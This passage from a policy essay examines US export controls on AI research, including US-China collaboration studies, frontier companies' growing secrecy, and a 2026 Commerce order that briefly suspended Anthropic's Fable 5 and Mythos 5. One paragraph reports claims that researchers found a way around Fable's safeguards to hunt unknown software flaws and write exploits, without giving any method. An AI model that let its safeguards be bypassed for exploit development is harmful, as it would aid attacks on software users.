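The figures are less reliable than they look because OpenAlex has probably merged some people who share a name. The first study placed 15 of the authors in the United States in 2025, including some at a Boston children's hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for people building a Chinese language model. It also showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between the two countries, which is not part of his public biography. Such errors add foreign employers and extra citations to a person's record, so the true share of authors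 who never left China may be higher, and the impressive records of the American-trained group may be partly inflated.

There is also an error in the other direction. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff among its authors. Foreign training matters less in those jobs, so counting them may make the engineers look more home-grown than they are.

### Who gains more from exchange

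Which country benefits more also depends on what China lost. In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared two groups of researchers in China: those who had often written with Americans but never with Europeans, and those who had often written with Europeans but never with Americans. After 2018, citations to the first group's work fell by about 6 per cent and their papers in top journals by about 9 per cent. Those who had relied on a senior American to lead the project lost the most.

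The loss was also larger than the Americans' share of authorship would suggest. Aghion and colleagues estimated that losing an American who was one of four authors on a top-journal paper reduced a Chinese colleague's output by about one whole paper, rather than a quarter of one.

The table compares the two countries' losses. The studies used different methods and covered different fields, so small differences between the figures mean little.

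| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Citations to scientists who had worked with the other country** | Down about 10% in the life sciences (Jia and colleagues) | Down about 6% across science (Aghion and colleagues) |
| **Scientists with partners in the other country, 2018** | 99,000 (Aghion and colleagues) | 146,000 (Aghion and colleagues) |
| **Share of top-journal papers with an author who had worked in the other country** | About a third (Aghion and colleagues) | About half (Aghion and colleagues) |
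| **Output of other exposed groups** | Down 8–11% for ethnically Chinese researchers (Flynn and colleagues) | Little or no fall for researchers who relied on American papers (Flynn and colleagues) |

China seems to have had somewhat more to lose in joint research. In *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, an earlier version of their study, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022) also found that the fields hit hardest by the NIH inquiries grew more slowly in both countries. The relationship was somewhat steeper in China, but it is only a correlation.

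The two Chinese results in the table don't conflict, because they concern different groups of researchers. Flynn and colleagues studied researchers in China who had cited American papers and could still read them, while Aghion and colleagues studied researchers who had worked with Americans and lost those partners. The contrast supports the House Select Committee's claim that a partner gets more from a joint project than from the published paper. It doesn't show how much of the benefit was tacit knowledge, since the American colleagues may have done much of the work.

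China's overall loss is harder to estimate. The researchers in Aghion and colleagues' sample lost about 355 top-journal papers a year, or 1 per cent of China's total. The team also estimated a 20 per cent loss by assuming that everyone else who lost American partners was affected in the same proportion. Even if the larger estimate is right, China's output of top papers kept rising. A policy meant to hold China back would have delayed it at most, and Jia and colleagues' results suggest that it also set back American scientists.

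The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, argues that the United States now has more to lose than policymakers assume. In November 2025 it published *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper by two science policy scholars, Simon and Wagner (2025). They report that nearly 30 per cent of the world's scientific papers now have an author in China, almost twice the American share, and that China has also moved ahead in the top journals. The number of US-China papers fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. American work with the European Union and India grew over roughly the same period, so scientists were not giving up on foreign partners in general.

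Simon and Wagner conclude that cutting ties would deprive Americans of access to leading research and insight into what China can do. They would still protect the most sensitive fields, and they want both governments to build on the science agreement they renewed in December 2024. In a later Quincy brief, Simon (2026) argues that limits on Chinese students also risk hurting the United States more than China.

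The paper is right that a policy designed for a China that only copies is out of date. Its evidence that Americans are losing access is weaker. Publication counts don't show who leads in a given field, and Americans can read Chinese papers without co-writing them. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in the United States kept citing Chinese research about as often as before, at least until 2019. So the Quincy argument depends on tacit knowledge, as the Select Committee's does, and is strongest in fields where China is ahead.

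Joint papers usually help both the United States and China, and the evidence that they help the United States more is weak. When a Chinese scientist settles in the United States, however, it gains a researcher whom China loses. The most persuasive evidence that openness gives the United States an edge over China is therefore the number of people who come and stay.

This matters for the doctoral student working on cheaper training. If the student takes a job in California, the United States keeps the laboratory's unpublished know-how and benefits from a good deal of schooling in China that American taxpayers didn't pay for. If the student goes home, China gets both. Of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 stayed and ten left for China. A rule strict enough to keep out those ten would probably have kept out most of the 87 as well.

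But the ten included Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went on to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now use. Returning scientists also seem to improve their co-authors' work. The Stanford centre's 2026 summary reports that when scientists in China first wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of their work, as measured by citations, rose by about 8 per cent that year and about 15 per cent after three years. Those gains were mainly in chemistry and physics, and nobody seems to have measured them for AI. If they were as large there, a few returnees could benefit China much more than their number suggests.

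## What narrowing would reach when companies do the frontier work

Yang builds his models at a company, as does nearly everyone else at the frontier. Companies can use the fundamental research exclusion, but only for work they intend to publish. The leading American companies now disclose much less about how they train their models than they did a few years ago. A narrower exclusion would therefore miss much of the research its supporters have in mind.

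### Who does frontier AI research

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counts notable new models every year for its AI Index. The latest count, in *Research and Development* (2026), covers 95 models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, and companies and universities produced five together. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42.

Epoch AI selects models by hand for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations, so its list doesn't include every model. But a different selection seems unlikely to close a gap of 87 to one.

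According to Stanford HAI, academia still produced 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and companies produced 11.5 per cent, although the companies' share was about a quarter in the United States. A rule about papers would therefore mostly affect different people from a rule about frontier models.

Computing power explains much of the difference. Companies account for the largest training runs in HAI's data. The January 2025 control on model weights used a threshold of 10^26 training operations. One Nvidia H100 chip, running at a realistic 40 per cent of its top speed, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so it would need almost 8,000 years to complete a run of that size. A well-equipped university group with 100 of these chips would need about 80 years, while a company with 100,000 could finish in about a month.

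### How the companies stopped publishing

In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all of today's language models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data in some detail. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, computing power and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and was delaying strategically important ones on generative AI by six months.

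HAI's figures show the same trend. In 2020 developers released the training code for about as many notable models as they withheld it for. In 2025 they withheld it for 80 of the 95 and made it open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models. They still publish some research, including a good deal on safety.

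The exclusion has never covered proprietary research, which includes any method a company keeps to itself. So as the companies have become more secretive, more of their work has come under the EAR without any change in the rules. This makes little practical difference to them, because training methods are normally EAR99.

Company research meant for publication can qualify for the exclusion, but it is often unclear whether a company intends to publish. A university group usually knows from the start that it is free to publish, while a company's researchers may work for a year before their managers decide whether they can. According to BIS, the technology becomes subject to the EAR once the company decides to restrict it, which leaves some doubt about its status in the months before that decision.

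A company that embargoes a paper for six months to stay ahead of its competitors, rather than to protect a patent, is also arguably restricting it for proprietary reasons until the embargo ends.

### Five cases

The table applies the four ways of narrowing to five pieces of AI research, all on making training cheaper. It assumes that a narrower definition would cover only basic research, that the ban on partners would apply to federal money, as the SIRA Act would, and that the published work comes with some unpublished know-how. "Reaches" means only that the EAR would apply. Whether anyone needed a licence would still depend mainly on the Commerce Control List.

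| | Position now | Narrower definition | AI removed from the exclusion | Ban on listed Chinese partners | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A company's unpublished training method** | Subject to the EAR; usually no licence | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| **A company's published paper** | Paper exempt; unpublished details may have the exclusion | Reaches the details, not the paper | Reaches the details, not the paper | Escapes, unless the work has federal money | Only under a new law |
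| **An open-weights release** | Exempt once anyone may download it | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes, unless the work has federal money | Only under a new law |
| **A university project on a company's computers** | Has the exclusion if the company leaves the researchers free to publish | Reaches the unpublished know-how | Reaches the unpublished know-how | Escapes, unless the work has federal money | Only under a new law, or if the company insists on them |
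| **A federally funded university paper** | Paper exempt; unpublished know-how has the exclusion | Reaches the know-how, not the paper | Reaches the know-how, not the paper | Reaches work with listed partners | Possible as a condition of the grant |

None of the four changes would affect the company's secret method, which is probably the most valuable item in the table. BIS can already control it by adding an entry to the Commerce Control List, and the exclusion doesn't prevent this.

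Removing AI from the exclusion would put a company that publishes its methods in the same legal position as one that keeps them secret. The exclusion now gives the more open company a small advantage, since its researchers can discuss unfinished work with foreign colleagues without worrying about the export rules. That advantage would start to matter if BIS added training methods to its export control list.

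Almost none of the proposals to narrow the exclusion would restrict open weights, because a separate exemption covers published information. Only something like the ban that Gladstone AI proposed would stop a company from releasing them.

A university project that runs on a company's computers is the most complicated case. The exclusion covers the group's research if the company donates only computer time, even if the company also checks drafts for its own confidential information. If the company can veto the paper, the exclusion doesn't apply until the company approves publication. And if one of the company's engineers explains a secret training method to the group, that method is an input, which the exclusion doesn't cover. A Chinese doctoral student in the group might hear about both the research and the secret method in one meeting, and the university's compliance office would have to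 work out which parts the exclusion covered.

This group may also have no federal grant, in which case bans on partners and clauses in grants would not apply to it. If Congress made federal money too troublesome, some AI groups might therefore turn to companies, which have the computing power these groups are short of. The government would then know less about the research than before.

The federally funded paper is the only one that all four changes could reach. It is also likely to involve small models, and NSF already knows who is working on it.

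### The rule on closed model weights

The Biden administration tried to control frontier companies directly with its January 2025 rule on the weights of advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't restrict open weights, and it also intended to exempt closed models weaker than the best open ones. It didn't need to amend the fundamental research exclusion, because the exclusion never covered secret weights.

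In May 2025, before the rule had any real effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The entry for model weights remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it.

Industry and foreign governments had objected to the rule, which also set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with caps for particular countries. The control on weights was withdrawn with the rest of the rule, so this is weak evidence about whether such a control could have worked.

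### The order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, just after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the same administration went further than the rule it had dropped. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, Fable is a limited version of Mythos 5, a more advanced model that the company had kept to a small group of users because of cybersecurity fears.

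On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model, or give access to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

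The letter didn't describe the security concern in any detail. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, another American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that would let users search for unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that this was serious. The company said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government hasn't published that evaluation, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

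The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos and, according to Tech Policy Press, exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, says Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, among other commitments. By 1 July, Fable was available worldwide again, according to Fortune (2026).

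### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal authorities. The emerging technologies provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's failed attempt to list AI that year, allows interim controls on such technologies if they are essential to national security. A section of the EAR lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

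Both are real powers, but they fit the order poorly. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner in the world. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown also points out that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some members think BIS doesn't have it yet.

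Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion. A user never sees Fable's weights, design or code. But according to the essay, giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights probably is an export.

The government's best argument would be about distillation, which is copying a model's abilities through its answers. The essay compares this to working out a program's source code from its object code, which is also possible, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. The comparison makes legal sense, but it probably understates the practical danger, since the House Homeland Security Committee thinks much of China's recent progress depends on such copying.

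The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption for published software, because so many people had access to Fable. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has hardly published it.

The fundamental research exclusion played no part in this, because Fable and Mythos were commercial products with secret weights. The government restricted two of the most capable models in the world in an afternoon, using existing rules and without changing how those rules treat university research. But it may not be able to do this often, since the legal basis is doubtful and each order depends on a private letter.

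The order also imposed on a company the kind of restriction that some critics of the exclusion want for university laboratories. Anthropic's foreign researchers could no longer work with a model that some of them had presumably helped to build. Lutnick exempted them from the order on Mythos after two weeks. He may have concluded that keeping them out did more harm than good, though he said in his letter only that there were "appropriate safeguards" for the partners.

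S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other departments had not done a review because none was required. A June executive order had set up a voluntary scheme in which companies show the government their new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't take part. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

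Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, using 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List for new items that need control before they have a permanent entry. If BIS described worrying models there by their technical features, every company would know whether its models were controlled.

### Moving protection to the private sector

Cole Donovan, a former assistant director for research security at the White House science office, made a broader version of this argument a few months before the order. In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, he argued that the government concentrates on universities although companies produce or pay for most of the sensitive research (Donovan 2026, *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*). He wanted it to make more effort where research is closer to a product.

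Donovan would rely mainly on contracts. The government can't classify what a company discovers with its own money, but it can pay the company to accept security requirements, and it could defer the costs of clearances and protective technology. He prefers this to export controls, which he thinks have a "dismal history" of keeping knowledge from spreading.

The idea suits frontier AI quite well. A contract would have a firmer legal basis than Lutnick's letter, because the company would have agreed to it. It would also do less damage to open science than a similar clause in a university grant, since the company already keeps most of its training methods secret. The main harm to outsiders would come if a company would otherwise have published methods once they stopped being commercially useful, but a contract kept them secret for many years.

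But the government has less to offer these companies than it does professors, because a frontier company with large commercial revenues doesn't need a research grant. Donovan concedes that some firms will refuse government money to keep their freedom, and that there are "no easy answers". He also warns that tighter rules on American companies may push their foreign customers towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Since June the government has had another kind of leverage, because a company that turns down a contract now has to consider whether a letter might follow.

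Donovan also sees a weakness in NSDD-189, the policy that defenders of the exclusion rely on. It uses classification to restrict sensitive research, but he says NSF and the NIH have no officials with the authority to classify new information. They can refer a case to another agency, but he has been told that this almost never happens. He wants the heads of the funding agencies to have this authority, along with the staff and secure offices to use it.

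His other advice on universities is less clear. He wants agencies to apply the official definitions of basic and fundamental research more strictly, noting that many projects they call basic have an obvious application. Yet he also says that most applied research would be worse off if it were closed, and that NSDD-189 was right to include it. These views are compatible if agencies use the strict definitions only to select projects for review, and then leave most of them open. If BIS used them to decide what the exclusion covers, it would get the result Donovan warns against.

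### How much Chinese open models leave to control

Controls on American companies achieve less if people can get models that are nearly as good from China. According to Quartz, the AI Index found that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. This comparison covers all Chinese models, not just those with open weights, but many of the strong ones do have open weights, and no American agency can disable a copy that someone abroad has downloaded.

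The figure needs some caution because it predates Fable 5 and everything American companies have released since, and because a small difference in test scores can hide a larger one on difficult work. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month average lag may be a better guide. Seven months is long enough to matter for a model that can find unknown software flaws, because defenders could use the time to fix them.

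Whether the Fable order withheld anything depends on the same comparison with other public models. If those models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, the order barely hindered foreign hackers and took a useful product from hundreds of millions of ordinary users. If Fable could do something new, as the government said, the order kept that capability from foreigners for a couple of weeks.

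BIS accepted this limit in January 2025, when it decided not to control closed models weaker than the best open ones. If it had kept that rule, every strong open model from China would have reduced the number of American models worth controlling.

The limit is less strict for training methods, which a downloaded model doesn't reveal. So Chinese open models are a good reason not to restrict access to most finished American models, but a weaker reason not to guard the companies' unpublished methods. Chinese companies may find those methods independently, but doing so would take time and computing power.

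### Ideas and people from universities

Supporters of narrowing can reasonably reply that although companies do the expensive final work, many of their ideas and most of their researchers come from universities. A government that monitored only the companies would learn of an important method after professors had published it.

A good example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo released in 2022. It rearranges the central calculation in a transformer so that the chip spends less time moving data, which makes training faster without changing the results. AI companies in China and the United States soon adopted it. It was the sort of work that the Chinese doctoral student's group does, and Dao and his colleagues didn't need a frontier company's computers for it.

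Small groups can still produce strong results in other ways. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. HAI credits this largely to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Knowing how to do this would help Chinese engineers, who are short of advanced chips.

These examples show that university-style research matters, but a narrower exclusion would not have kept either result from China. The FlashAttention team published its paper and its code, so both would have stayed exempt. Under a narrower definition, the group might have had to be careful about foreign members for a few months before publication, but people in Beijing could still have downloaded the method on the same day as people in California. To keep the method from China, the government would have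 had to stop publication, and American companies would also have had to do without it or wait for clearance to see it.

The argument about people is stronger. Students take tacit knowledge with them when they join a company, some work there as interns before they graduate, and some professors also hold company posts. A Chinese student who leaves for Beijing after several years in this environment may take knowledge that neither the university nor the company has published.

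However, the American companies recruit from the same students. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. If that is roughly right, the country is already getting far fewer of the people it needs, and a rule that made universities more wary of Chinese students would reduce the number further.

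A narrower control could cover the secrets that pass between companies and universities. BIS could list the training methods that companies use for their largest models, with a threshold so high that no university could reach it alone. If a company engineer brought such a method into a university laboratory, it would be a controlled input, and a Chinese student there would need a licence to see it. The student's ordinary research would still qualify for the exclusion.

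Most of the burden would fall on the companies. Many of their Chinese researchers would need licences to keep doing their jobs, and BIS would have to decide which of them to trust. It could approve them as a group, as Lutnick did with Anthropic's foreign staff, but then the control would do little about researchers who later return to China.
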